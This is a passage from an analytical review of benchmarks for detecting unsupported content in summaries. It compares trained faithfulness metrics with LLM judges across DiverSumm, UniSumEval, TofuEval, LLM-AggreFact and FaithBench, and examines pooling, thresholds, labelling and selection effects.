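| Unsupported sentences per summary | 1.1 | 0.4 |
| Annotators | Three per summary | Three crowd workers, who saw Claude 2.1's verdict |
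| Choice of documents | No selection for errors | Claude 2.1 had found an error in at least one of the nine summaries |

The original labels also differed in type. DiverSumm labels each summary as faithful or not, while UniSumEval gives the percentage of its sentences that are faithful. Zhong and Litman converted each type of label into the other and found that the trained metrics' performance falls with both. With percentages, MiniCheck-FT5's correlation with the labels drops from 0.57 to 0.10, while GPT-4o's drops only from 0.59 to 0.51.

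### What happens when subjects are pooled

The DiverSumm figures in the comparison above are misleading because they combine government reports and arXiv papers. INFUSE has an AUC of 80.4 on the reports and 71.3 on the papers, but 87.2 on both together. Bespoke-MiniCheck scores 79.6 on the reports and 74.8 on the papers, but 61.9 on both together.

Unlike an average, the AUC for all subjects together can fall outside the range of the AUCs for each subject, because it also counts pairs of summaries from different subjects. Suppose subject A has 80 unfaithful summaries and 20 faithful ones, and subject B has the reverse. There are 10,000 pairs of a faithful and an unfaithful summary, and in 6,400 of them the faithful one is from B and the unfaithful one from A. A metric that orders summaries at random within each subject has an AUC of 50% on each. If it also scores every B summary above every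 A summary, it ranks those 6,400 pairs correctly, along with half of the 3,200 same-subject pairs, so its overall AUC is 80%. If it scored every A summary above every B summary instead, its overall AUC would be 20%.

Bespoke-MiniCheck's apparent gain on LLM summaries therefore comes from pooling. The next table gives the AUC averaged over each dataset's subjects, then the results for government reports alone, the only subject in both datasets. The last two columns show how well each system separates individual sentences.

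| AUC, % | Subject average, DiverSumm | Subject average, UniSumEval | Reports, DiverSumm | Reports, UniSumEval | Sentences, DiverSumm | Sentences, UniSumEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniCheck-FT5 | 75.9 | 53.0 | 74.6 | 48.8 | 74.5 | 68.9 |
| INFUSE | 75.9 | 47.8 | 80.4 | 47.4 | 75.6 | 62.3 |
| AlignScore | 76.7 | 56.6 | 82.0 | 58.6 | 72.7 | 66.9 |
| Gemini | 69.5 | 71.3 | 68.0 | 70.6 | 70.5 | 70.5 |
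| GPT-4o | 73.7 | 69.4 | 68.4 | 72.8 | 74.9 | 75.9 |
| FineSurE | 68.4 | 69.1 | 68.8 | 77.7 | 76.7 | 77.2 |
| Bespoke-MiniCheck | 77.2 | 69.5 | 79.6 | 73.1 | 76.5 | 82.4 |

When each subject is scored separately, Bespoke-MiniCheck loses about 8 points between DiverSumm and UniSumEval, while GPT-4o, Gemini and FineSurE hardly change. The trained metrics still lose at least 20 points. They lose between 23 and 33 on government reports alone, so a change of subject doesn't explain their fall. However, the government reports in UniSumEval average about 6,300 words, compared with about 2,000 in DiverSumm, and their summaries are less than half as long as DiverSumm's.

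LongEval and UniSumEval both include science fiction, and all of these systems did worse on it in UniSumEval, the newer dataset. INFUSE's correlation with the labels fell from 0.69 to −0.15, and GPT-4o's fell from 0.78 to 0.40. However, LongEval's published balanced accuracies are consistent with an unusual split of 5 faithful summaries and 75 unfaithful ones, so any result based on its yes/no labels depends on just five summaries.

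### Length and thresholds

The trained metrics fall much less when they score sentences instead of summaries. MiniCheck-FT5 and AlignScore lose about 6 points and INFUSE about 13. The sentence figures still pool subjects and summarisers, but they suggest that the metrics' scoring of single sentences changed much less than their ranking of whole summaries.

The number of errors per summary may explain the difference. Each trained metric rates a summary by averaging its sentence scores. Several unsupported sentences clearly lower that average, but a single one may lower it by less than the random variation in the other scores. UniSumEval has an average of 0.4 unsupported sentences per summary, so more of its unfaithful summaries probably contain only one unsupported sentence.

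Averaging sentence scores also makes the usual threshold of 0.5 unreliable, even on summaries from fine-tuned systems. The government report summaries in DiverSumm have 15 sentences on average. If one sentence scores 0 and the other 14 score 1, the summary scores 0.93, far above the threshold. MiniCheck-FT5 ranked the DiverSumm summaries well, with an AUC of 88.1, but its balanced accuracy was only 55.3 because the threshold was in the wrong place.

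Zhong and Litman also counted the sentences that each system flagged. The percentages below follow from their counts.

| | AlignScore, DiverSumm | AlignScore, UniSumEval | FineSurE, DiverSumm | FineSurE, UniSumEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences flagged | 1,388 of 3,143 | 904 of 5,299 | 1,312 of 3,143 | 1,129 of 5,299 |
| Unsupported sentences caught | 78% | 39% | 90% | 73% |
| Faithful sentences wrongly flagged | 40% | 15% | 36% | 17% |
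| Flags that were correct | 18% | 17% | 22% | 25% |

AlignScore caught half as many of the errors in UniSumEval, but it also raised far fewer false alarms. Higher overall scores on UniSumEval, with the threshold unchanged, would explain much of both changes. Its sentence-level balanced accuracy fell from 68.7 to 61.9, a real loss but a much smaller one than the drop in its catch rate.

Some of the apparent false alarms may have flagged real errors. Zhong and Litman looked at the 200 DiverSumm sentences misjudged by the most systems. Annotators had labelled 177 of them free of errors, but many of these labels seem to be mistakes. For example, one of the sentences breaks off after the words "the implications of".

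### The same documents, three kinds of summariser

UniSumEval allows a much better comparison because it uses the same documents and labelling for every summariser. Zhong and Litman split the long-document results into summaries by fine-tuned BART and Flan-T5, by four open LLMs (Phi-2, Mistral, Llama 2 and Mixtral), and by three proprietary ones (GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4-turbo and Claude 2.1).

| Correlation with human scores | Fine-tuned | Open LLMs | Proprietary LLMs |
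|---|---|---|---|
| INFUSE | 0.27 | 0.19 | 0.06 |
| AlignScore | 0.40 | 0.30 | −0.04 |
| MiniCheck-FT5 | 0.24 | 0.28 | −0.02 |
| GPT-4o | 0.54 | 0.43 | 0.02 |
| Gemini | 0.59 | 0.41 | 0.14 |
| Bespoke-MiniCheck | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.01 |
| FineSurE | 0.47 | 0.42 | 0.07 |

In the first column, where BART and Flan-T5 generated the summaries, all four LLM-based systems beat all three trained metrics. Their lead in UniSumEval therefore does not depend on LLM-written summaries. DiverSumm's summaries also come from fine-tuned systems, but there the trained metrics did about as well as the LLM-based ones or better, so something other than the summariser must account for much of the reversal. Within UniSumEval, the ranking of all eleven evaluation systems barely changes when the summaries come from open LLMs instead of fine-tuned systems, with a rank correlation of about 0.8.

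The way annotators labelled UniSumEval is a likely cause. When Lee and colleagues gave annotators only highlighted source passages, agreement between annotators was 0.28. It rose to 0.55 when they also saw Claude's verdict, and to 0.63 when they saw both the verdict and its reason. Labels that depend this much on one LLM could easily favour other LLMs as judges.

Results on the short news articles in UniSumEval support this explanation. On those articles, QAFactEval and SummaC-Conv correlated with human scores at only 0.14 and 0.07, compared with 0.65 for a GPT-4 judge. The same two metrics reached 0.58 and 0.59 on news in the three-subject study. Both tests used news articles and, for the most part, prompted summarisers, so differences in labelling and in the choice of articles are more likely to explain the gap than subject, length or the use of LLMs.

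The third column looks like a collapse, even for the LLM judges. But the proprietary models left little variation for a metric to detect. Annotators found no error in 98.1% of GPT-4-turbo's sentences about long non-dialogue documents and 99.3% of Claude's, compared with 89.5% for BART. If human scores vary with a standard deviation of *s* and a metric adds independent noise with a standard deviation of *e*, their correlation is

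*s* / √(*s*² + *e*²)

With *e* at 30 points, the correlation is 0.55 when *s* is 20 and 0.16 when *s* is 5. A metric that is equally good on both kinds of summary could therefore produce most of the drop in the table.

Catch rates and false-alarm rates don't shrink in this way, and Zhong and Litman report both for each group of summarisers. The figures below are separate averages for the three trained metrics and for three LLM-based systems (GPT-4o, Gemini and Bespoke-MiniCheck).

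| | Fine-tuned | Open LLMs | Proprietary LLMs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful sentences wrongly flagged, trained metrics | 11% | 24% | 32% |
| Faithful sentences wrongly flagged, LLM-based | 9% | 6% | 3% |
| Extrinsic errors caught, trained metrics | 51% | 56% | 37% |
| Extrinsic errors caught, LLM-based | 64% | 47% | 7% |

The LLM-based systems' fall from 64% to 7% is large, but it is based on few errors. The published percentages are consistent with only 42 extrinsic errors in the proprietary models' summaries, and some of those are debatable. One is GPT-4's sentence that a story "explores themes of isolation, adaptation, and the risks and ethical dilemmas" of colonisation. Annotators marked it as an extrinsic error because the story never states its themes, but many readers would accept it as a fair description. Other errors are clearer, such as GPT-3.5 calling a character a space pirate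 when he hunts space pirates, which GPT-4o detected.

The trained metrics' false alarms are firmer evidence because they are measured on faithful sentences, which are plentiful in every group. On the same documents, these metrics wrongly flagged nearly three times as many faithful sentences from proprietary LLMs as from fine-tuned systems. Differences in subject matter or annotators can't explain the increase, but longer or more heavily reworded sentences might. A user who kept the old threshold would reject about a third of these LLMs' faithful sentences.

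## TofuEval and LLM-AggreFact, benchmarks made from LLM outputs

UniSumEval's annotators saw an LLM's verdict before giving their own, which may have favoured LLM judges. TofuEval is a useful check on this because professional linguists labelled its LLM summaries and wrote their own reasons for the labels. It later became part of a larger benchmark, LLM-AggreFact, which also includes the fine-tuned models' summaries from AggreFact's FTSOTA group. The same metrics therefore have published scores on both kinds of summary.

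### Interviews and council meetings

*TofuEval* (Tang, Shalyminov and colleagues, 2024) uses transcripts of 50 broadcast interviews and 50 city council meetings, each 800 to 1,200 words long. An LLM proposed three topics for each transcript. Five LLMs (GPT-3.5-Turbo, Vicuna-7B and three sizes of WizardLM) then each wrote one summary per topic, which produced 1,479 usable summaries with 3,966 sentences in total. The prompt asked for fewer than 50 words, but most of the models exceeded that on average, and their average lengths ranged from 44 to 73 words.

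The linguists labelled every sentence as consistent or inconsistent with the transcript and explained each inconsistency. A summary counted as faithful only if every sentence was consistent. Agreement between the linguists was modest, with a kappa of 0.42 on interviews and 0.34 on meetings. They often disagreed because a sentence had been labelled inconsistent for leaving something out. The researchers used the written explanations to remove such labels, without knowing which model had written each summary. This review could not find errors that the linguists had missed.

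GPT-3.5-Turbo made at least one error in 24% of its interview summaries and 15% of its meeting summaries. The figures for the other four models ranged from 37% to 51%. Errors were therefore much easier to collect from these summaries than from GPT-3's news summaries.

### Main and marginal topics

About three-quarters of the topics were central to their transcript, and the rest were marginal. The table gives balanced accuracy on single sentences.

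| Balanced accuracy, % | Interviews, main | Interviews, marginal | Meetings, main | Meetings, marginal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlignScore | 69.2 | 76.2 | 61.2 | 78.6 |
| SummaC-Conv | 67.6 | 73.0 | 62.6 | 77.3 |
| SummaC-ZS | 66.1 | 73.9 | 63.9 | 80.6 |
| QAFactEval | 53.9 | 74.0 | 58.0 | 75.8 |
| GPT-4 | 64.9 | 80.2 | 67.5 | 90.3 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 61.6 | 68.9 | 56.0 | 65.0 |
| WizardLM-13B | 59.8 | 53.5 | 58.8 | 56.6 |
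| Vicuna-13B | 54.0 | 54.8 | 49.6 | 61.9 |

The four older metrics and both GPT judges did better on marginal topics. Tang and colleagues attribute this to extrinsic errors. When a transcript barely mentions a topic, most of the LLMs fill the summary with information from their training. Detectors catch these additions fairly easily, perhaps because they include names and events that aren't in the transcript. GPT-3.5-Turbo instead tended to write about something else, or occasionally to state that the transcript did not discuss the topic.

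The explanation is plausible but probably incomplete. On meetings, AlignScore caught 37% of the unsupported sentences about main topics and 83% of those about marginal ones. The older metrics caught roughly 80% of extrinsic errors overall, so even if every marginal-topic error were extrinsic, the change in error type would barely account for the rise. The additions on marginal topics may also have been cruder, and so easier to catch. By a rough count, each marginal-topic column includes only about 40 unsupported sentences, so GPT-4's 90.3% has a wide margin of error.

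The gap matters for transfer because the summarisers and transcripts were the same in both cases. Changing what the LLMs were asked to write about changed GPT-4's accuracy on meetings by 23 points and AlignScore's by 17, so a single accuracy figure for "LLM summaries" can't cover both cases.

### Older metrics against LLM judges

AlignScore and both versions of SummaC beat every LLM judge except GPT-4 in all four columns, and they also beat GPT-4 on the main topics of interviews. This counts against the idea that LLM summaries simply made the older metrics obsolete. It also shows that these metrics can work on dialogue, although the SummaC metrics scored close to chance on Ramprasad and colleagues' short chats.

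Tang and colleagues gave the older metrics an advantage by choosing the metrics' thresholds on labelled TofuEval summaries, while the LLM judges received only a prompt. *MiniCheck* repeated the comparison with each threshold fixed at the midpoint of the metric's range. SummaC-ZS still scored 69.5 on interviews, ahead of six of the eight LLM judges tested, but on meetings it scored 71.0 and beat only Gemini-Pro.

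Balanced accuracy also hides a large difference in how the two kinds of detector fail. On the main topics of interviews, AlignScore caught 62% of unsupported sentences and wrongly flagged 24% of supported ones. GPT-4 caught 31% and wrongly flagged 1.4%. Across the summarisers, 17.5% of such sentences were unsupported, so 1,000 sentences would produce roughly these results:

| | AlignScore | GPT-4 |
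|---|---|---|
| Unsupported sentences caught, of 175 | 109 | 55 |
| Supported sentences wrongly flagged, of 825 | 197 | 12 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 36% | 82% |

AlignScore has higher balanced accuracy than GPT-4. An editor who checks every flag by hand would waste far less time with GPT-4, but it misses twice as many unfaithful sentences as it finds.

### What LLM-AggreFact contains

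*MiniCheck* pooled ten labelled datasets into LLM-AggreFact. Each item has a claim, one or more source documents and a yes/no label for whether the documents support the claim. The benchmark's maintainers later added an eleventh dataset, RAGTruth (LLM-AggreFact, *A Leaderboard for Grounded Factuality*).

| Dataset | What the metric checks | Written by | Test items | Unsupported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
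| AggreFact, CNN/DM | Whole summaries | Fine-tuned models | 558 | 10% |
| AggreFact, XSum | One-sentence summaries | Fine-tuned models | 558 | 49% |
| TofuEval, interviews | Summary sentences | LLMs | 726 | 24% |
| TofuEval, meetings | Summary sentences | LLMs | 772 | 19% |
| WiCE | Wikipedia claims | People | 358 | 69% |
| REVEAL | Steps in a chain of reasoning | LLMs | 1,710 | 77% |
| ClaimVerify | Sentences from search answers | AI search engines | 1,088 | 27% |
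| FactCheck-GPT | Single facts from answers | LLMs | 1,566 | 76% |
| ExpertQA | Answers to experts' questions | LLMs and search systems | 3,702 | 20% |
| LFQA | Long answers to questions | LLMs | 1,911 | 41% |
| RAGTruth | Summaries, answers and text written from data | LLMs | 16,371 | 8% |

The leaderboard page describes the collection as labelled data "over strong LLM outputs", and *FactCG* (2025), which introduces a later checker, describes it as errors from recent language models. Neither description fits the fine-tuned summaries in the first two rows. The TofuEval part also seems to differ slightly from the published dataset. The part has about 4,900 sentences across its development and test sets, and *MiniCheck* counts six LLMs, while Tang and colleagues list five.

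### How MiniCheck makes its training errors

A summary of a TofuEval interview shows the kind of error MiniCheck was built to catch. One sentence says that airlines blame weather and labour problems, which they call beyond their control, and that experts disagree. The travel expert in the transcript rejects the labour excuse, but on weather he says "I understand." Only one of the summary sentence's four facts is unsupported.

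Older metrics such as FactCC were trained on claims altered to introduce errors, which prepares a metric for the particular errors its developers thought of. *MiniCheck* instead leaves the claim unchanged and removes its support from the document.

The first batch starts from about 400 claims that people wrote for Wikipedia. To make each unsupported example, GPT-4 leaves a necessary sentence out of the document and then checks whether the document still supports the claim. In 53% of cases it did, and the developers discarded the document. They also built shorter claims from subsets of each claim's facts. A document that no longer supports the full claim may still support a shorter one. The same claim appears with both labels depending on the document, so the model can't learn to judge a claim by its wording alone.

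For the second batch, the developers cut about 300 news articles into three parts each and had GPT-4 summarise every part in a sentence. They then deleted sentences from each part, rechecking the facts in its summary sentence after each deletion. They also checked those facts against the other two parts of the article, which sometimes support them indirectly. This batch trains the model on summary sentences written by an LLM.

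The two batches total 14,000 synthetic examples, and the developers added 21,000 from ANLI, an existing entailment dataset. The synthetic examples raised the best model's balanced accuracy by 15 points on XSum, 20 on TofuEval's interviews and 22 on its meetings. They thus helped on summaries from both kinds of system, and somewhat more on those by LLMs.

The synthetic labels are far from perfect. Three of the researchers labelled 80 examples by hand, and the synthetic labels matched their consensus about 79% of the time. One disputed claim was that a couple married in the village of Spean Bridge, while the document mentions only that they lived there after the wedding. This resembles the circumstantial inferences in GPT-4's dialogue summaries.

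The examples may also be too simple. *FactCG* counted how many linked relations a reader has to follow in the source to verify a claim. Among supported claims in RAGTruth's LLM summaries, 57% needed two or more relations, compared with 29% in MiniCheck's second batch. FactCG's own training data use claims that need up to four.

### The same metrics on old and new summaries

*MiniCheck* tested 18 checkers on all ten original datasets, with the threshold fixed at the midpoint. The table shows nine of those checkers on the four datasets that consist only of summaries. The first two columns cover summaries from fine-tuned models, and the last two cover summaries from LLMs.

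| Balanced accuracy, % | CNN/DM | XSum | Interviews | Meetings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlignScore | 52.4 | 71.4 | 69.2 | 72.6 |
| SummaC-ZS | 51.1 | 61.5 | 69.5 | 71.0 |
| SummaC-Conv | 65.2 | 54.5 | 63.7 | 62.8 |
| QAFactEval | 54.3 | 62.1 | 61.3 | 65.7 |
| DAE | 50.8 | 59.1 | 65.1 | 69.5 |
| MiniCheck-FT5 | 69.9 | 74.3 | 73.6 | 77.3 |
| GPT-3.5 | 63.2 | 72.4 | 66.8 | 73.4 |
| GPT-4 | 66.7 | 76.5 | 71.4 | 79.9 |
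| Claude 3 Opus | 65.2 | 72.4 | 74.1 | 82.4 |

All 18 checkers had a higher average on the two datasets of LLM outputs than on the two datasets of outputs from fine-tuned summarisers, and the mean rose from 62 to 69. This is the opposite of what one would expect from the argument against transfer.

AlignScore averages (52.4 + 71.4) / 2 = 61.9 on fine-tuned summaries and (69.2 + 72.6) / 2 = 70.9 on LLM summaries, a gain of 9 points. The whole gain comes from its low score of 52.4 on CNN/DM, since its XSum score of 71.4 is already as high as its average on LLM summaries.

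CNN/DM is also the only one of the four in which each item is a summary of several sentences. Its items average 58 words, compared with 21 to 25 in the other three, so one unsupported sentence is easy to lose among supported ones. Two further results point to length as the problem:

- When *FactCG* chose a separate threshold for each dataset, AlignScore rose from 52.4 to 63.5 on CNN/DM. Its gain from fine-tuned to LLM summaries shrank from 9 points to about 5.
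- When *MiniCheck* split every item into single facts and required all of them to pass, AlignScore rose by 13 points on CNN/DM, but by only 2 on interviews and less than 1 on meetings.

The ranking of the checkers tells a similar story. The rank correlations below follow from the published scores of all 18.

| Rank correlation | XSum | Interviews | Meetings |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN/DM | 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.57 |
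| XSum | – | 0.66 | 0.80 |
| Interviews | – | – | 0.80 |

The checker rankings on CNN/DM and XSum are no closer to each other than to the rankings on the LLM datasets, which suggests that the type of summariser doesn't decide which checker does best. The XSum ranking is much closer to the ranking on council meetings than to the one on CNN/DM. MiniCheck-FT5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus are the top three on both the fine-tuned average and the LLM average, though in a different order.

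Lower in the ranking, the choice of checker would sometimes change. On summaries from fine-tuned models, GPT-3.5 averages 67.8, about 6 points above AlignScore's 61.9, but on LLM summaries AlignScore leads by 0.8. Most of GPT-3.5's lead on the first set came from AlignScore's badly placed threshold, since tuning the threshold raises AlignScore to 66.5. Among the seven older specialised checkers, the rank correlation between the averages on the two sets is only 0.57, and SummaC-Conv falls from second on the first set to fifth on the LLM summaries.

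These comparisons don't isolate the effect of the summariser, because the fine-tuned summaries are of news, the LLM summaries are of dialogue, and different annotators labelled the two sets. LLM writing could make errors harder to detect, while single-sentence items could make them easier to detect. But the results show that switching to LLM summaries doesn't necessarily lower a metric's score, and that a ranking of metrics based on one-sentence news summaries can hold reasonably well on LLM summaries of meetings.

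### What the average combines

The leaderboard ranks checkers by the unweighted average of their scores on the eleven datasets. Summaries from fine-tuned models make up 4% of the test items but 18% of the average. TofuEval also makes up 18% of the average, and the other seven datasets make up 64%. RAGTruth has more than half of all the items but counts the same as WiCE, which has 358 Wikipedia claims.

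A checker can therefore rank higher without being any better at summaries. In the original ten-dataset test, AlignScore averaged 70.4 and GPT-3.5 averaged 69.6, although GPT-3.5 was 2.6 points ahead on the four summary datasets. AlignScore's higher overall average came mainly from an 11-point lead on LFQA, which contains long answers to questions.

Differences on a single dataset can also be mostly noise. The CNN/DM part has only 57 unsupported summaries. *FactCG* reports that its training data added 10 points there with one base model and almost nothing with another.

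### Checkers from 2025 and 2026

When the leaderboard opened, the top checker was Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B, trained on synthetic data from a large Llama model. *GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026) reports that on 15 November 2026 "decision models", which answer closed questions with probabilities instead of text, held the top five places. The best of them, Nimble-v4-max from Bespoke Labs, averaged 79.5, as did Hobbs and Hinson's own commercial system, which combines three models' answers under fixed rules. The table also includes Qwen3-32B, a general LLM that *HalluGuard* (2025) tested as a baseline.

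| Balanced accuracy, % | CNN/DM | XSum | Interviews | Meetings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (2024 test) | 66.7 | 76.5 | 71.4 | 79.9 |
| MiniCheck-FT5 (2024) | 69.9 | 74.3 | 73.6 | 77.3 |
| Qwen3-32B (2025 test) | 69.1 | 76.3 | 72.0 | 82.2 |
| Clef (2026) | 67.3 | 75.7 | 75.3 | 81.1 |
| Jev 1.13.0 (2026) | 67.2 | 75.5 | 74.5 | 83.7 |
| Nimble-v4-max (2026) | 67.6 | 78.6 | 73.3 | 82.4 |
| GauntletScore (2026) | 76.5 | 75.0 | 74.7 | 80.4 |

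Progress in checking summaries has been slow, whether fine-tuned models or LLMs wrote them. Nimble-v4-max scores 1.5 points higher than GPT-4 did in 2024 on summaries from fine-tuned models, and 2.2 points higher on TofuEval. On the other six original datasets, the gain averages 3.9 points, including 8.3 on ClaimVerify and 6.7 on WiCE. Most of the improvement in the headline average therefore comes from datasets outside summarisation. Faulty labels may be holding scores down, since *Verifying the Verifiers* (2025) found mislabelled and ambiguous items in these datasets.

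GauntletScore's result on CNN/DM is the exception. It caught 33 of the 57 unsupported summaries, while one of its component models caught 21 on its own. Of the 15 summaries that the system judged correctly and this model got wrong, Hobbs and Hinson found that eight depended on checking a long summary one sentence at a time. Length is therefore again the likely difficulty on CNN/DM. The 95% interval for GauntletScore's result runs from 69.8 to 83.0, which includes the next best system's 70.1.

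*FaithLens* (Si, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports much larger gains in a different set of tests. The 8-billion-parameter checker trained for the paper beats GPT-5.2 and o3 on average over LLM-AggreFact and one further dataset. In the same tests, the reasoning version of DeepSeek-V3.2 outscores GPT-4o by 24.5 points on CNN/DM, 1.9 on XSum, 12.0 on interviews and 14.5 on meetings. Those gains, too, appear on both fine-tuned and LLM summaries. But the scores are not comparable with the leaderboard's. On ExpertQA, GPT-4o gets 68.3 in *FaithLens* and 59.6 in FactCG's tests, and none of the leaderboard's six best systems exceeds 60.6. *InFi-Check* (2026) uses filtered versions of the datasets and a different accuracy measure, so its results can't be added to the table either.

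## FaithBench and the summaries on which detectors disagree

On FaithBench, a benchmark made up entirely of LLM summaries, most detectors have a balanced accuracy close to 50%, far below their usual scores on TofuEval or AggreFact. FaithBench's developers chose its passages because detectors disagreed about their summaries, which lowers scores regardless of where the summaries came from. The low scores alone therefore don't show that detectors do worse on LLM writing.

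### Ten LLMs and four labels

*FaithBench* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2025) contains 750 labelled summaries (up from 660 in the 2024 preprint), ten for each of 75 short passages. Nine of the sixteen researchers were at Vectara, which sells a detector called HHEM. The ten summarisers, from eight LLM families, are GPT-4o, GPT-3.5-Turbo, two sizes of Llama 3.1, and one model each from the Gemini, Claude, Mistral, Phi, Command-R and Qwen families.

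The passages come from Vectara's public leaderboard, and some were designed to trick LLMs. One mentions the song "Hourglass" by the duo Disclosure and James Taylor's album *Hourglass*. GPT-4o's summary put the song on Taylor's album.

Eleven annotators, mostly specialists in detecting such errors, marked and labelled suspect passages in the summaries. At least two annotators read each summary separately, then discussed their disagreements. Each summary takes the worst label it received. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

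| Label | Meaning | Example | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent | The passage supports everything | – | 175 |
| Benign | Unsupported, but acceptable given common knowledge or reasoning | "Tesla's Model S is sold for $79k" becomes "Model S is made by Tesla" | 74 |
| Questionable | People may disagree about whether it is an error | A delay of 2 hours 45 minutes becomes "almost 3 hours" | 77 |
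| Unwanted | Contradicts the passage, or adds something that is not benign | Someone orders a pizza, and the summary calls it "yummy" | 424 |

Even GPT-4o has an unwanted error in 40% of its summaries, and Mistral-7B in 69%. The passages were deliberately chosen, so these rates don't show how often the models make errors in general.

### Scores close to chance

To test detectors, Bao and colleagues counted unwanted and questionable summaries as unfaithful and the rest as faithful. In the preprint, twelve detectors scored between 44.9% and 57.7%, and GPT-4-Turbo scored highest. The published version lists 20 combinations of detector and prompt, which score between 48.7% and 62.3%. The table shows some of these, with the LLM judges using the simpler of two prompts. RAGAS and TruLens split a summary into claims and have an LLM check each one.

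| Detector | Balanced accuracy, % | Used to select passages? |
|---|---|---|
| RAGAS with GPT-4o | 62.3 | No |
| o1-mini | 61.2 | No |
| TruLens | 61.1 | No |
| GPT-4o | 56.2 | Yes |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 56.0 | No |
| HHEM-2.1 (commercial) | 55.3 | No |
| MiniCheck, three versions | 50.1 to 55.2 | No |
| TrueTeacher | 52.9 | Yes |
| HHEM-2.1-Open | 52.0 | Yes |
| AlignScore-large | 52.0 | No |
| True-NLI | 51.0 | Yes |

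Vectara's own detectors do no better than most others, so there is no sign that the company tilted the test in their favour.

Counting benign summaries as faithful lowers some detectors' scores. A detector that flagged every unsupported statement, and nothing else, would catch every unfaithful summary but also flag all 74 benign ones. It would pass only 175 of the 249 summaries counted as faithful, for a balanced accuracy of 85%, which is still far above any of the actual scores.

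### How selecting for disagreement lowers accuracy

Bao and colleagues wanted their annotators to focus on difficult cases, so they ran five detectors on all the summaries: Google's True-NLI and TrueTeacher, HHEM-2.1-Open, and GPT-4o and GPT-3.5-Turbo as judges. They then ranked the passages by how many of their ten summaries the detectors disagreed on. They kept the top 115 passages, each with at least seven contested summaries, and later removed any with noisy text or unfamiliar sports terms.

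If the five detectors split three to two on a summary, either the three are right or the two are, so their average accuracy on that summary is 60% or 40%, however good they are elsewhere. Their average across such summaries therefore can't exceed 60%. The same limit applies to balanced accuracy, because the limit holds separately for the faithful summaries and the unfaithful ones.

If each detector is normally right with probability *p* and they make their mistakes independently, the majority is right on a share *p* of the three-to-two splits. Their average accuracy on those summaries is then

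0.6*p* + 0.4(1 − *p*) = 0.4 + 0.2*p*

and the share of all summaries that split three to two is 10*p*²(1 − *p*)².

| Usual accuracy of each detector | Summaries that split three to two | Average accuracy on those summaries |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 58% | 52% |
| 70% | 44% | 54% |
| 80% | 26% | 56% |
| 90% | 8% | 58% |

On summaries where the detectors disagree, a group of detectors that are right 90% of the time overall scores only 4 points higher than a group that is right 70% of the time. Four of the five detectors used to select FaithBench's summaries have published scores on the benchmark, and these average 53.0%. Selecting for disagreement would produce a low average like this whether the detectors were good or poor.

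The actual filter was looser, since a passage needed only seven contested summaries out of ten. Up to three could be easy, and if all five detectors got those three right, the detectors' average could reach 0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 100%, or 72%.

On the verdicts behind the published scores, many of the contested summaries also can't have been three-to-two splits. Bao and colleagues report each detector's macro-F1, the average of its F1 scores on faithful and unfaithful summaries. Together with the balanced accuracy and the label counts, this gives the number of summaries each detector flagged: about 22 for True-NLI, 56 for HHEM-2.1-Open, 89 for GPT-4o and 98 for TrueTeacher. A three-to-two split needs at least two flags, so at least one must come from these four detectors. Their flags total about 265, so at most about 265 of the 750 summaries can have split that way. Yet the selection rule requires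 at least 525 contested summaries. Either GPT-3.5-Turbo, the fifth detector, was alone in flagging hundreds of them, or the team used different prompts or settings for the selection.

A summary that only one of five detectors flags has much the same effect on the average. The detectors' average accuracy on it is 20% if it is unfaithful and 80% if it is faithful. Balanced accuracy gives unfaithful and faithful summaries equal weight, so the average over all such summaries is exactly 50%.

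### Detectors that took no part in the selection

This arithmetic doesn't apply to MiniCheck or AlignScore, which were not used to select the passages. If their mistakes were unrelated to those of the five detectors that were used, they would keep their usual accuracy on contested summaries. Instead they scored between 50% and 55%, so these summaries are hard for them too.

That could be a failure of transfer, but it could also result from how the summaries were selected. Detectors often have trouble with the same things, such as borderline statements or support spread over several sentences, and a filter for disagreement picks out those cases. It would probably pick them out of BART's summaries too.

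No fine-tuned summaries went through the same filter, so there is no control to separate these explanations, though much of the material for one exists. About 63% of the articles on Vectara's original leaderboard come from XSumFaith, Polytope, SummEval and FRANK, which include human-labelled summaries by earlier systems, some of them fine-tuned versions of BART and PEGASUS. Researchers could run the same five detectors on those summaries, keep the passages with the most disagreement, have the same annotators relabel them, and test MiniCheck on the result. If MiniCheck scored 50% to 55% there too, the filter would be enough to explain its FaithBench score. If it scored 70%, the difference would be good evidence that its accuracy does not transfer. It would also help to know how often the five detectors disagreed on each kind of summary before any filtering, since less accurate detectors generally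 disagree more.

### LLM summaries without the filter

Some of the same researchers later ran one set of detectors on four benchmarks in *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (Tamber, Bao and colleagues, 2025): AggreFact's FTSOTA summaries, the summaries in RAGTruth, TofuEval's meeting summaries and FaithBench. (RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, means answering from documents that a search has supplied.) Only FaithBench selects summaries on which detectors disagree. The LLM judges in this table use Luo and colleagues' step-by-step prompt.

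| Balanced accuracy on whole summaries, % | FTSOTA (fine-tuned) | RAGTruth (LLM) | TofuEval (LLM) | FaithBench (LLM, filtered) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 80.4 | 85.1 | 81.6 | 62.5 |
| o3-mini-high | 82.6 | 83.2 | 75.6 | 63.3 |
| Qwen-2.5 72B | 78.4 | 81.3 | 83.4 | 58.3 |
| Bespoke-MiniCheck | 79.9 | 79.4 | 78.8 | 55.7 |
| MiniCheck-RoBERTa | 74.2 | 66.3 | 54.4 | 55.0 |
| TrueTeacher | 77.6 | 61.6 | 57.4 | 53.3 |
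| AlignScore-large | 72.7 | 52.8 | 57.4 | 50.3 |

GPT-4o does slightly better on the two unfiltered sets of LLM summaries than on summaries from fine-tuned systems, but its score drops by about 20 points on FaithBench. Qwen follows the same pattern, and Bespoke-MiniCheck's score is steady across the other sets and drops only on FaithBench. For these detectors, switching from fine-tuned systems to LLMs is clearly not enough to cause the drop. The LLMs in FaithBench are generally newer, but GPT-3.5 and Mistral-7B wrote summaries for both RAGTruth and FaithBench.

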